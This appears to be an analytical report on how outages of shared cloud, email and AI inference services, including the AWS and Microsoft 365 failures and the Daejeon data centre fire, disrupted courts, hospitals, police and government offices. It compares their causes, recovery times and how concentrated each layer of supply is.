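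American agencies can buy stronger separation. AWS runs its GovCloud regions for the US government as a separate partition with its own identity service, and AWS's *Partitions* describes the boundary as hard. The UK region is in the same commercial partition as the Virginia region.

An institution can also depend on the us-east-1 region in Virginia because it chose to put something there, or because a supplier did, such as the provider of an AI service. Computer Weekly asked AWS why the fault had affected HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, and AWS referred the question to HMRC (*Government faces questions about why US AWS outage disrupted UK tax office*). Brent Ellis, an analyst at the research company Forrester, inferred that at least part of HMRC's system depended on us-east-1, either by design or through software from a supplier that used the region.

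The government did not seem to have a clear picture either. In the House of Lords the next day, Viscount Stansgate asked whether the operators of affected British sites had known that their data was in America. The minister, Lord Leong, replied that most businesses and the government knew AWS had a large market share, and that he was not sure what the question meant. But a department can know that it uses AWS without knowing which of its functions depend on the Virginia region, and it would have needed to know that to see that it was exposed to this outage. A week later, PublicTechnology reported an official estimate that up to 60% of the government's systems were on cloud platforms, mostly those of AWS, Microsoft and Google. More detailed figures on the split between the three were not available.

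### Which public bodies lost services

In a parliamentary debate republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2025), Lord Leong named four affected British bodies: HMRC, the Home Office, the driver licensing agency (DVLA) and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits. He was not aware of any effect on the Ministry of Defence. According to a written answer on 29 October, in Parallel Parliament's *Amazon Web Services* (2025), the same four bodies were affected and the cost was not yet known.

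Only HMRC's problems are public in any detail. From about 9:30 a.m., people who tried to sign in to file a tax return or check their tax details received an error message, according to Scott's *What does the AWS outage mean for Making Tax Digital?* (2025). Employers also had trouble sending payroll reports (*HMRC impacted by Amazon internet problems*, 2025). The problems were over by the next day, and ICAEW's *Tax news in brief* (2025), a bulletin from an accountants' professional body, covered them in two sentences. The same bulletin reminded employers that one payroll tax payment was due on 22 October, two days after the outage. HMRC's work was disrupted but did not stop, and most people can file a tax return a day later. Ministers did not describe what failed at the other three bodies, so it is unclear whether any benefit payment or border check was late.

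Incoming satellite data at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal weather agency, dropped nine minutes after the fault began. The failure affected virtually all of its satellite service's products. NOAA (2025) first expected the disruption to end by 12:00 UTC, but AWS's later problems kept interrupting recovery, and NOAA was still processing delayed data that evening. NOAA's *JPSS Science Products Data Delay* (2025) reports that processing stopped for 1 hour 31 minutes for three polar-orbiting satellites and that the agency later recovered all the delayed data. NOAA's notices mention no missed forecast or warning, although late satellite data is less useful to forecasters.

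The US patent office's online filing system had intermittent interruptions. USPTO's *Patent Center Affected by Amazon Web Services (AWS) Outage* (2025) directed people who could not file online to other filing methods. These mattered because an inventor who files a day late can lose priority to a rival.

There appears to be no public record of a court closing or an emergency number failing because of this outage. The Ministry of Justice was not on Lord Leong's list. Its reply to a parliamentary question on 28 October, in Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Justice* (2025), mentions no disruption to courts, but this is weak evidence because the question was about preparations for an internet outage. Some lawyers were affected. Smokeball (2025), which sells software to law firms, reported problems with searching, messaging and email that lasted until the early evening in the central US. The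 contrast with CrowdStrike's failure is plausible, because clerks' and dispatchers' own computers kept working this time, and courts whose systems did not depend on AWS's Virginia region could stay open.

Telephone helplines were a less reliable fallback than they might seem, because Amazon Connect, which AWS sells to organisations that run call centres, was also failing for much of the day. Callers heard busy tones, error messages or silence, and some staff could not sign in to take calls. AWS does not name the affected customers, but an office that ran both its website and its helpline on AWS in Virginia could have lost both.

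The MP John Hayes asked how HMRC and the DWP would keep critical services running in a major internet outage, and both told Parliament that they had plans. According to PublicTechnology, HMRC's minister answered that most of its core systems would keep working, because private links connect its offices to its hosted services, and that it had manual processes for services to the public. This answer is more reassuring about a broken internet connection than about a cloud outage, because a private link to a server does not help if the server is unavailable.

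### Waiting instead of repairing

AWS customers had almost nothing to repair, unlike CrowdStrike's. AWS's engineers corrected the address record once, and within 15 minutes customers everywhere could connect to DynamoDB again. AWS restored nearly everything in under 15 hours, whereas recovery from the CrowdStrike outage took about ten days. A small council without engineers could recover about as quickly as a large bank, and institutions did not have to compete for technicians.

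*AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet-monitoring company ThousandEyes, found that recovery varied between services even after AWS had declared everything normal. Customers' applications still had to reconnect and work through a backlog of requests, as NOAA did with its satellite data. But an institution could do little to shorten the main outage unless it had already prepared a working copy of its systems elsewhere.

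A staged rollout would not have helped, because the defect was in software that had been running normally and no new release triggered the failure. AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct them, which suggests that other regions had the same defect. Those regions did not fail because the race condition depended on a rare coincidence of timing, which occurred in only one region. CrowdStrike's update, by contrast, delivered the trigger to every customer at once. Using two regions that run identical software is therefore a good defence against a rare accident of timing, but a poor one against a faulty change that reaches both.

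The region's average availability is high. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes figures from Roman Siewko, a consultant, who put it at 99.84% over the year to 25 October 2025 and 99.95% over five years. The five-year figure means about 22 hours of downtime, about two-thirds of which came from this one outage. The shared service in the earlier five-institution example would be down for twice as long.

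On 29 October, nine days after the AWS outage, a failure of Microsoft's Azure cloud disrupted online services at several British departments. The services were working again within hours, according to Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2025). Moving every department from AWS to Azure would not have prevented them from failing together, because the Azure outage would have affected them all.

### The fire at South Korea's government data centre

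Many people in Britain concluded that the state should depend less on American companies. In the Lords, Lord Harris asked whether the country needed more sovereign capability. Owen Sayers, a security architect with long experience in the public sector, told Computer Weekly that nationally important services are best delivered under national control. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo and so has a commercial interest in the question, made a similar argument.

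South Korea already had national control of its government data centres, which it runs through the National Information Resources Service. On the evening of 26 September 2025, less than four weeks before the AWS outage, batteries caught fire at the service's headquarters in Daejeon. The fire directly damaged 96 government systems. Officials shut down another 551 as a precaution, according to Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway*. Most of the stopped systems were therefore not directly damaged, but they shared a building and could not run safely until engineers had restored its air conditioning and humidity control. The government later raised the number of stopped systems from 647 to 709.

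W.Media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025) reports that the fire affected the main government portal and financial and tax services. It also affected local government, and Busan activated its disaster headquarters two days after the fire. An attack on the building could have had the same result.

After 13 days, 27.2% of the 709 systems were running again, and it took 21 days to reach half. After four weeks, 481 systems (67.8%) were running, according to Asia Business Daily's *Restoration Rate of Government Network Systems Reaches 67.8%*. Six of the 40 systems in the highest grade were still down. The government had said in the first days that the 96 damaged systems might take up to a month to restore (Lee, 2025, *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*).

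A data backup is of little immediate use without other machines to run it on. Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way* reports that 95 of the 96 damaged systems had backups. But none had server disaster recovery, meaning standby machines ready to take over, and only 4.3% of the servers at the Daejeon headquarters did, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*.

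The system without a backup was G-Drive, where civil servants stored their work documents. The fire destroyed all 858 terabytes stored there. Nearly 191,000 officials had storage on G-Drive, and since 2018 the government had advised them to save their files there instead of on their own computers. If they had kept the files on their own computers, which were spread around the country, most of the files would have survived a fire in Daejeon. NOAA, by comparison, expected to lose no data in the AWS outage.

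Daejeon and Virginia had almost opposite weaknesses. AWS's separate zones are designed to contain a fire, and a Korean system spread across three of them would probably have survived the one in Daejeon. But the servers in Daejeon did not depend on an address record in Virginia. National ownership protects a government against some dangers, such as a foreign supplier cutting off its service. It also lets the government order a second site and standby machines, which South Korea had not done for the systems that burned.

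The country's disease control agency lost its reporting system for a month but kept its core function going. Within hours it was taking reports of the most dangerous infections by telephone. For other diseases, local health centres sent in cases through online forms from Naver, a South Korean internet company. They reported 3,913 cases this way, against 4,098 in the official records completed afterwards, and some of the difference probably came from later laboratory results. The forms could stand in for the state-owned system because they ran on a commercial cloud service that did not depend on the building in Daejeon.

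## Shared email and office software: the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

Institutions use email to communicate with the public and with each other. If a court and a police force both lose it, neither receives incoming messages, and they lose their usual way of telling each other about the problem. Many institutions now buy email as a hosted service, which the supplier runs on its own machines and delivers over the internet. These customers have no mail server of their own to repair, and a fault in the service can affect them without any update to their computers.

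On 12 and 13 November 2026, Microsoft 365 failed for most of a day. *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure* (Kehoe, 2026) reports that Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, received at least 1,000 complaints from each of more than 90 countries and territories. Of the three outages, this one came closest to disrupting courts, legislatures, police forces, hospitals and government offices at the same time. But computers still started, unlike in the CrowdStrike failure, and staff could use any program that did not depend on Microsoft's servers.

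### A defect that needed heavy traffic

Gateway servers pass requests from users' laptops and phones to Exchange Online, the email service in Microsoft 365. When the gateways stopped responding, most users could not open their mailboxes in the Outlook program, in a web browser or on a phone, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of Microsoft's final report.

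Microsoft released its preliminary report only to customers' account administrators, but Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) quotes from a copy. In July, Microsoft changed the gateway software to fix an earlier problem. It released the change gradually over several weeks, noticed nothing wrong, and ran it worldwide for more than three months.

The change contained a latent defect that could cause lock contention. When several processes on a server need the same data, one locks it while the others wait. The wait is normally too short to notice, but if requests arrive faster than the lock becomes free, the queue grows until the server stops answering.

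Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, said the defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores (Spiker, 2026, *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*). This makes sense because more cores let more processes run at once and compete for the same lock. Microsoft's load tests, run on older, less powerful machines with a different mix of traffic, missed the defect.

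A staged rollout would have limited the CrowdStrike failure, but it gave no protection here. Staging tests a change only under the conditions that occur during the rollout, and the combination of conditions that made this defect dangerous had not yet occurred at the gateways.

### How a failover for Teams brought down email

Microsoft has two independent gateway systems, a primary and an alternative, with different designs, so a fault in one need not affect the other. Exchange Online already depended on the primary system. Teams, Microsoft's program for chat and video meetings, used the alternative until about 15 hours before the outage, when a problem triggered a switch to the primary. The Teams traffic added to the load on the primary gateways and changed its pattern, and isolated servers began to fail in some regions.

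Nearly 14% of the primary gateways' capacity was also out of service. The preliminary report attributes this to an unrelated issue the previous day, whereas Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, attributes it to planned maintenance. Both may be correct, since Lamanna said that routine maintenance was scheduled to return the missing servers to use. The last condition was the daily peak in North American traffic.

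Microsoft considers this combination normal and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect. With the defect, some servers stopped responding, and the traffic management system sent their users to the remaining servers. Suppose that 100 servers usually share the traffic equally. With 14 missing, each of the others carries about 16% more than usual, and with 80 missing, each carries five times its usual load. Each failure made the next one more likely, and in less than two hours more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding.

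The failover moved Teams to a system that Exchange already used, which exposed Exchange to a problem that had started elsewhere. A shared fallback system can spread a failure from one service to another, even if the two did not depend on each other before.

Two gateway systems of different designs are a good defence against common-mode failure only for a service that can use both. Microsoft could move Teams, file storage and the Office programs off the failing gateways, so they recovered earlier than Exchange Online, which it could not move. Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage. Email had been running normally, yet it was disrupted far more than the service whose problem had triggered the failover. The outage also affected other companies' products that connect to Microsoft 365, including some services of the AI model Claude, according to ABC News.

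### Why the failure crossed regions

Microsoft divides its gateways into capacity units, and the boundaries between them should keep a failure in one region from spreading to the next, but they did not contain this one. The preliminary report attributes this to "a separate issue", which gives outsiders little information about the cause. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, counts the failed containment system as a cause of the outage, alongside the software defect and the reduced capacity.

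CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* summarises an analysis by Doug Madory of the network company Infoblox, which used internet traffic measurements to track how fast the failure spread. Santiago and Chicago were the first locations to lose much of their traffic. Fourteen minutes after the collapse began, half of the 32 worst-hit locations were handling less than half their normal traffic, and within an hour total Exchange traffic had fallen by 84%.

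The AWS defect required a rare coincidence of timing that stayed in one region, whereas the defect in Microsoft's gateways was triggered by heavy load, which can move between regions. When the traffic management system redirected users from failing servers to healthy ones elsewhere, it moved the load with them. Running identical software in several regions is therefore a much weaker defence when the regions also take over each other's work.

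### Why restarted servers failed again

Email programs keep trying to connect when they get no answer. During the outage, users' devices opened as many as 68% more connections than expected, while connections that carried a response from Microsoft fell to about 27% of the expected level. When a server restarted, few others were working to share the extra demand, and it ran into the same defect and stopped again.

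Researchers call this pattern a metastable failure, in which the first fault creates conditions that keep the outage going after the trigger is gone. Moving Teams off the gateways again therefore could not restore email on its own.

Lamanna said the automatic recovery process was not designed for so many unresponsive servers. Microsoft can normally reverse a recent change quickly, but this one was several months old, so engineers had to write an update that restored the affected code to an earlier, working state. They then took groups of servers out of service, installed the update, restarted them and put them back, sometimes handling more than half of a region's servers at once. Working in large groups presumably helped because the returning servers could share the waiting traffic.

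| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Microsoft starts to release the change that contains the defect |
| 11 November | A separate problem or maintenance leaves nearly 14% of gateway capacity out of service |
| 12 November, early hours | Teams moves to the gateways that Exchange uses |
| 12 November, 16:20 | Engineers receive a high-priority alert, and the official outage begins |
| 12 November, 17:35 | Exchange traffic starts to collapse |
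| 12 November, 19:20 | Engineers have established that missing servers, not extra users, are overloading the rest |
| 12 November, 22:00 | Restarts and attempts to bypass faulty components have not worked |
| 13 November, about 11:20 | Exchange traffic picks up again |
| 13 November, 16:10 | The official outage ends |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

Microsoft's official figure for the length of the outage is 23 hours and 50 minutes. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) puts it at almost 18 hours, because it counts from the collapse in traffic, rather than the first alert, to the return of traffic. Redmond's organisation also lost email for nearly 18 hours (*The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, 2026). The shorter figure is probably the better guide to how long a typical institution was without email, although the effects varied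 by region and some customers had partial access.

Those 18 hours covered different parts of the working day in different countries. On the US east coast, they ran from 12:35 p.m. on Thursday to 6:20 a.m. on Friday, so many offices lost an afternoon. British offices lost Friday morning and sometimes more. In Sydney, they ran from 4:35 a.m. on Friday until after 10 p.m., which covered the whole working day.

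### Courts

Maine's emailed requests for protection orders remain the most worrying case. Mail systems usually retry messages that they cannot deliver at first, and Microsoft cleared a backlog of email after the service returned. Most requests sent on Thursday afternoon were therefore probably delayed rather than lost, so "disruption" is probably the right description for most applicants. But an email that arrived on Friday did not help anyone who needed an order on Thursday night and had no other way to request one.

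In other American cases, the outage mostly affected schedules. Lotz found several court documents in which lawyers asked for more time or told judges that the outage was affecting their work. These cases count as disruption because lawyers could ask a judge for more time and the judge could grant it.

Breese (2026) reports in *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure* that English courts at several levels cancelled or delayed cases. One was the Manchester trial of nine men accused of raping a woman whose husband had drugged her. "We are learning of the dangers of relying on computers and data systems," the judge said. A short delay in a long trial is disruptive, and it is hard on a complainant or witness who has prepared to give evidence that day. Delays to urgent hearings, such as those that decide whether a newly charged person stays in custody,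 would be more dangerous, but Breese does not report any.

The outage's disruption to the UK Supreme Court was limited because people could still reach the court through its portal and contact forms, which did not end in a Microsoft mailbox. The Supreme Court of the Philippines also announced that the outage had affected it.

### Parliaments

Members and staff of the House of Commons lost email and some other Microsoft services on Friday 13 November. The services came back gradually during the day and were normal by 18:00. The House still met as planned, which UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Digital Service* (2026), a written answer on behalf of the House of Commons Commission, attributes to business continuity arrangements.

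The loss of email also disrupted work in the US Congress. Legislators without email have trouble arranging votes or answering constituents, but a chamber can debate and vote without it.

A smaller Microsoft failure had affected the Scottish Parliament more a year earlier. The parliament suspended voting during the Azure outage of October 2025, and its members had gone home by the time Microsoft confirmed at 9 p.m. that its services were running again, according to the political magazine Holyrood. The Scottish Parliament votes electronically, whereas members of the Commons walk through one of two lobbies to vote. The effect of an outage on a legislature depends on whether the failed service carries its votes or only its correspondence. The Scottish votes could be held later, so this too was disruption, but it would have been paralysis if a law had been due to expire that night.

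Despite the Commons' success during the outage, its digital service is reviewing how Parliament would communicate with members and staff, and help them keep working, if normal services were unavailable.

### Police and emergency services

British police forces asked people to telephone while their online forms were down. They could still hear about emergencies and send officers, so the outage disrupted their work without stopping it.

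The police forms failed while the Supreme Court's forms kept working, probably because the police forms delivered their reports through Microsoft 365 and the court's forms did not. A web page can look normal even if the system that should receive the completed form is down, so an institution that lists an online form as its substitute for email needs to know where the form sends its contents.

Telephones have the same weakness as the gateways that Teams moved to, because other people already depend on them, including people with emergencies. Britain reduces the risk with a separate number, 101, for non-urgent calls to the police, but both kinds of call can still need the same staff. A minister told Parliament three days later that there had been no major effect on critical services, so it is very unlikely that the extra calls swamped the emergency lines.

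Dispatchers can send crews by telephone and radio without using email, and crews around Phoenix kept going out. The CrowdStrike failure had been more dangerous for emergency services because it crashed dispatchers' computers.

The outage affected Australia's domestic intelligence agency and federal police, among other institutions, according to CNA's *Australia's spy agency, federal police hit by Microsoft outage* (2026). Health, police and government services in the country lost normal email for a full working day. On this evidence, "disrupted" describes them better than "crippled", the word used in The Queenslander's *Organisations scrambling after major Microsoft outage* (2026), because losing email does not by itself stop a police force from answering a call or an intelligence agency from following a suspect.

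### Health services

Almost every NHS trust in England had email problems, and some staff in hospitals and general practices went back to paper records. Breese reports that hospitals cancelled some appointments and operations, including caesareans. *NHS among UK services impacted by global Microsoft outage* (Lowden and Pye, 2026) reports that general practices, pharmacies and ambulance services also had problems, and that many told patients to contact them by means other than email.

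Emergency departments stayed open, so the outage disrupted the health service as a whole but did not stop it. Some functions could tolerate less delay than others. A hospital can usually postpone a routine appointment by a week, but it can postpone a planned caesarean only briefly, and the safe delay depends on the patient. If the hospital performed the caesarean within that time, the cancellation counts as a disruption.

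Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, told Parliament about a woman who could not send urgent cancer referrals and a pharmacist who could not dispense prescriptions. A one-day delay to a cancer referral is unwelcome but leaves time to act. But a patient who has run out of insulin may need it within hours, and a pharmacy that cannot dispense leaves that patient without it unless another pharmacy or a doctor can help.

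Ireland's health service, the HSE, agreed alternative arrangements for prescriptions with medical organisations, according to *HSE, Cork councils and State services hit by global Microsoft outage* (Cunningham, 2026). Such an agreement is useful because a doctor's paper or telephoned prescription helps only if the pharmacist is allowed to accept it. The HSE said the outage had not so far affected its services, according to the Irish Times' *HSE services affected as global Microsoft outage hits Ireland* (2026). In Canada, the hospital network Unity Health Toronto lost some email services but reported no effect on patient care.

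Common purchasing helps explain why the effects were so widespread in England. NHS England made a five-year agreement with Microsoft in 2023 for centrally provided licences. Scotland and Wales also have contracts with the company. *Schools, NHS services and GP practices across Scotland disrupted* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the outage affected at least 17 Scottish public bodies. Northern Ireland buys its health technology regionally and does not rely mainly on Microsoft. Comparing hospitals there with those in England could help measure how much the shared supplier mattered, but only if the comparison also counted the English organisations that Northern Irish hospitals exchange email with.

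### Government offices

As many as 99% of British civil servants use Microsoft for communications, including those at the Ministry of Defence and the Department for Work and Pensions. Breese writes that the machinery of government "ground to a halt". That is too strong if it means that the state stopped performing its core functions, but it may fairly describe the morning in an office that mainly handles correspondence.

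Local governments also lost their usual contact with the public. Austin, Texas, could not send or receive email, and councils in Cork reported problems with email and online services. These cases count as disruption as long as residents had another way to make an urgent request. It is less certain that they did in the American cities where the outage also affected telephones, the obvious substitute.

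Institutions had to publicise the substitutes without email. Baltimore and the Maine courts put notices on their websites. The city of Austin, the NHS, the UK Supreme Court and several police forces posted on the social network X. This worked because X and the websites were still running, but it helped only people who looked there. Many institutions were also using X as their emergency noticeboard, and one company controls it. Microsoft 365 and X would be unlikely to fail together if the causes were unrelated, but an institution that also publishes its emergency telephone number on paper does not have to rely on X being available during a Microsoft 365 outage.

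### The British government's assessment

On 16 November, the minister Ian Murray told the House of Commons that emergency departments had remained open and that there had been "no major critical service impacts". He admitted that the incident could have been more serious if it had lasted longer.

The first part of this assessment is reasonable if "critical" means emergency care and the police response to urgent calls. It is less convincing if the word also covers cancelled operations and pharmacists who could not dispense. Murray also spoke only three days after the outage, when hospitals and courts might not yet have found every late referral or missed request. His statement is good evidence that no large emergency service collapsed, but weak evidence that nobody came to serious harm.

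His remark about a longer outage is easier to support. Email came back on a Friday, so many offices had a weekend to clear the backlog. If the same failure had begun on a Monday morning and lasted until Thursday, staff would have had to handle new work by telephone and on paper while the old work waited. Courts would have had more urgent requests to trace, and hospitals would have had fewer days on which they could safely reschedule an operation. The telephone and paper procedures that worked on 13 November would have needed enough staff to run for most of a week.

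## AI inference: what its users share and how it fails

The Microsoft 365 outage in November 2026 disrupted access to Outlook both for people and for the AI model Claude. Claude's maker, Anthropic, offers a connector that lets the model search a user's email, calendar and shared files. According to Anthropic's incident log (2026), many requests through the connector failed for just over 24 hours because of Microsoft's outage. The model itself was running on 12 November, so users could still paste in a document and ask for a summary.

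The next day, some Claude users could not sign in for about two hours. Later, errors affected the chatbot and the API, through which other companies' programs send requests to the model, for two and a half hours. Some scheduled tasks ran more than two hours late and others did not run at all. Anthropic logged these as separate incidents and gave no cause, and *Anthropic Reports Claude Login and Service Problems on Nov. 13* (EconoTimes, 2026) also treats them as separate from the connector failure. Microsoft's outage is the established cause of the connector failure, but any link to Claude's other problems is a guess. *Friday the 13th delivers tech horror show* (Mawson, 2026) blamed the outage for intermittent failures in Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, but it was published half an hour before Anthropic first reported the sign-in problem, so it is evidence only about the connectors.

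### The path of a request

When an official in a benefits office asks an AI assistant to summarise a file, the application may come from one company and the model from another. Microsoft's Copilot Chat, for instance, can use Anthropic's Claude Opus. In June 2026 Microsoft investigated a fault in which people who chose that model might get no response, according to a notice collected by the outage-tracking website IsDown (2026). An office that has a contract only with Microsoft can therefore depend on Anthropic too.

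The application checks who the official is, often through a login system shared by several products, so one fault can block access to them all. In July 2026 a single incompatible configuration disrupted login for ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and the OpenAI API (OpenAI, 2026). To a user, a login failure can look like a failure of the model. During a widespread Claude outage on 2 March 2026, most people who reported problems were getting errors when they tried to log in, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude hit by widespread service outage* (2026).

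A network gateway then filters out hostile traffic and passes the request on. Cloudflare runs such gateways for many unrelated websites. IsDown's *Downdetector.com, API and Explorer* (2025) records that Cloudflare's failure on 18 November 2025 degraded even the outage tracker Downdetector.

Next the request reaches the inference provider. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) describe the system they help run at Microsoft. A load balancer looks for machines with enough free capacity and groups requests into batches. An inference engine on those machines loads the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and computes the answer. Each model version can run short of capacity independently of the others. On 10 November 2026, for example, two new Claude models were overloaded for four minutes.

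Most of these machines are in data centres that another company owns. Anthropic uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. In May 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company and makes the competing model Grok, so two rival models can depend on the same company's data centres.

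Finally, the official's request needs chips and electricity. In October 2026, an underground cable fault cut the main power supply to one of the three zones in Google's London region, and a misconfigured controller contributed to the trouble that followed. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that services were disrupted for about six hours and that courts and hospitals were among the customers affected.

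### How concentrated each layer is

The most reliable market shares are the CMA's figures for cloud hosts, which put Microsoft and AWS far ahead of Google and everyone else. Those figures cover all cloud computing, and shares of inference alone are harder to measure because companies can sell the same model through several routes. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

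The available figures for applications and providers are customer counts. The number of Microsoft 365 subscriptions shows how many people Microsoft could reach with an AI assistant, though many of them may never use one. OpenAI reports more than 900 million weekly users. Neither figure measures how many courts or hospitals need these services to do their work.

Physical concentration is easier to see. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the size of data centres from satellite images and company filings. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates that the site has computing power equivalent to 276,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and 340 megawatts of electricity for the computers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates at least 830 megawatts for a second SpaceXAI site in Memphis and also lists Anthropic as its user. A fault at either site could remove a large amount of capacity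 at once.

Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI companies use. If it stopped deliveries, existing machines would keep running, but providers would find it harder to add capacity. A defective update to Nvidia's software could in principle stop rival providers at the same time, although there is no sign that this caused any of the 2025 or 2026 outages described below.

### Faults, bad configuration and overload

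Ranganathan and colleagues studied 156 serious incidents in Microsoft's inference service from April to June 2025. About 60% were failures of the inference engine, such as crashes, memory problems and requests that took too long. About 20% came from infrastructure, including faulty machines and delays in getting computing capacity. The rest were faults in a model's configuration or in how staff ran the service. About 28% of the incidents needed an urgent software repair. Engineers resolved many others by rerouting traffic or adding capacity.

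About 96% of the incidents affected only one endpoint, the address where a particular model receives requests, which suggests that most faults stay small. But about six incidents in three months spread further. The sample also contains no incidents from the two most critical grades on Microsoft's scale, where one would expect to find a failure of many models at once.

OpenAI has explained several larger failures. The dates and times here are in US Pacific time.

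| Date in 2026 | Length | What started it | What it disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 30 min | A scheduling program ran a large batch of queued tasks at once, which reduced capacity | API requests to several models, some Codex requests |
| 2–3 June | 2 h 15 min | A new configuration made a program open connections repeatedly to a shared system | ChatGPT logins and conversations, Codex, the API |
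| 14 July | 40 min | A routing change sent too much traffic to a small part of the available capacity | ChatGPT on the web |
| 23 July | 6 h 42 min | Another company's network maintenance removed routes to one region | ChatGPT, Codex, the API, work with files |
| 25 July | 51 min, then 34 min | An incompatible configuration, which an automated system later reinstalled | Logins, conversations and other functions across ChatGPT, Codex and the API |

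All five incidents began outside the models. OpenAI says that in March its models worked, but too few machines were available to run them. In June, according to OpenAI, a service that enforces usage limits malfunctioned and rejected Codex users as if they had made too many requests.

The longest failure was the only one that began outside OpenAI. On 23 July OpenAI's infrastructure provider reversed the faulty maintenance, but the provider's automatic attack protection then started to drop legitimate traffic. OpenAI moved some traffic to other regions and had to work with the provider to lift the protection. Institutions that used ChatGPT that day had to wait for the provider, with which they may have had no contract.

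A failure at OpenAI in December 2024 was broader than any in the table. The company had installed a new monitoring program on its machines, which run in hundreds of clusters. The program made every machine in a cluster send demanding requests to the cluster's control plane, and the control planes of most large clusters failed. The program was a coupling factor because it ran everywhere. Willison describes an outage of about four hours that affected nearly everything the company offered, in *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*.

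Customers' own programs can turn a brief fault into an overload. In a test, Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, ran 100 AI agents in parallel. When the provider returned a momentary error, all 100 retried at the same fixed interval and exceeded the provider's limits each time. A quarter of the requests failed permanently, although the original fault had passed. Random waiting times would have spread out the retries.

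### Wrong answers and missing models

Pandey and Singh consider silent failures more dangerous than visible ones. In one of their tests, two processes handled the same conversation at the same time, and the second overwrote what the first had saved. The model then answered without part of the conversation, while every technical check recorded a success. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) similarly notes that a model can produce invented facts while the service appears to work perfectly.

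A manual fallback is harder to use when an AI service returns faulty output instead of an error message. An official who receives a fluent summary of half a file gets no warning that they need to read the file themselves. If many offices use the same faulty service, they can all make similar mistakes without anybody reporting an outage.

A model can also become unavailable while the service around it stays up. Providers retire old versions, usually with notice, and a program that asks for a retired version by name then gets an error. All institutions that have not updated their programs start to get this error on the same day. Changes to a model that is still available are harder to detect. Pandey and Singh include them in their classification, but found no case with good enough evidence to add to their catalogue.

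### What the complaint counts measure

The most quoted figures on AI outages come from Ookla, the company that owns Downdetector. It counted six high-disruption days across four AI services in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Google's Gemini for seven, Microsoft's Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026).

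Ookla used 471 days of US complaints, from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. It counted a day as highly disrupted if a service received more than ten times its median number of daily complaints. As NoCode.tech explains, the median covers the whole period, which is a problem for a service that grew quickly.

Claude received almost no complaints in early 2025, and its regular volume began only in mid-July, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. Those quiet months lower its median. By 2026 it had many more users, so a smaller fault could pass the threshold. Without Claude, the count for early 2026 is 12 days, still twice as many as all four services had a year earlier.

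The method probably has the opposite effect on ChatGPT. If a service receives 1,500 complaints on a typical day, a day counts only when complaints exceed 15,000, and an outage that stops work in hundreds of offices might not reach that threshold. ChatGPT's median daily complaints also fell, from 2,157 in April 2025 to 1,166 in April 2026. The most widely used service may well be becoming more reliable.

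Complaints do not show the cause of a problem either, since a user who has reached a usage limit may complain in the same way as one whose provider has failed. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* adds that the same symptom can come from the application, the provider's routing, the cloud host or the network in front of them. Ookla's figures are good evidence that more people found AI services unavailable, but they do not reliably show how long the services were down or whether the services failed together.

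Luke Kehoe, Ookla's lead analyst, argues that AI is "a deeper single point of failure than cloud alone", because a customer takes on the provider's risks as well as the cloud's. This holds if the customer has no other way to do the task. Anthropic's own records support the argument for one service, its chatbot claude.ai, which had 98.82% uptime in the 90 days to 10 June 2026, or about 25 hours of downtime. By comparison, AWS's Virginia region lost about 22 hours in five years.

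### The June outage and the separate service for government

On 23 June 2026, errors affected several Claude models for about 85 minutes, from 14:08 UTC. IsDown's *Elevated error rate across multiple models* (2026) records that people could not connect, got blank answers or lost the earlier part of a conversation. ThousandEyes' outside monitoring also detected trouble from about 14:20, according to its *Claude Outage Analysis* (2026), so the evidence includes more than complaints. Users already had fewer models to choose from than usual because they had recently lost access to one called Fable 5, according to 9to5Google's *Claude is back online after major outage affects most models* (2026).

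Balaji (2026), in *Claude went down for everyone but the government*, wrote the day after the outage that Anthropic had identified the cause within six minutes but had not published it. Balaji suspects that demand had outgrown Anthropic's servers. The outage came at a busy hour, but that is weak evidence, and a software fault could equally have caused it.

Claude for Government reportedly stayed up. According to Balaji, it runs in a cloud that the data company Palantir operates for the US government, on infrastructure approved under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services. Balaji's article comes from a marketing firm and is not an ideal source, but Anthropic's earlier uptime figures fit the claim. In the 90 days to 10 June, Claude for Government was up 99.92% of the time. It was down for less than two hours, compared with about 25 hours for the public chatbot.

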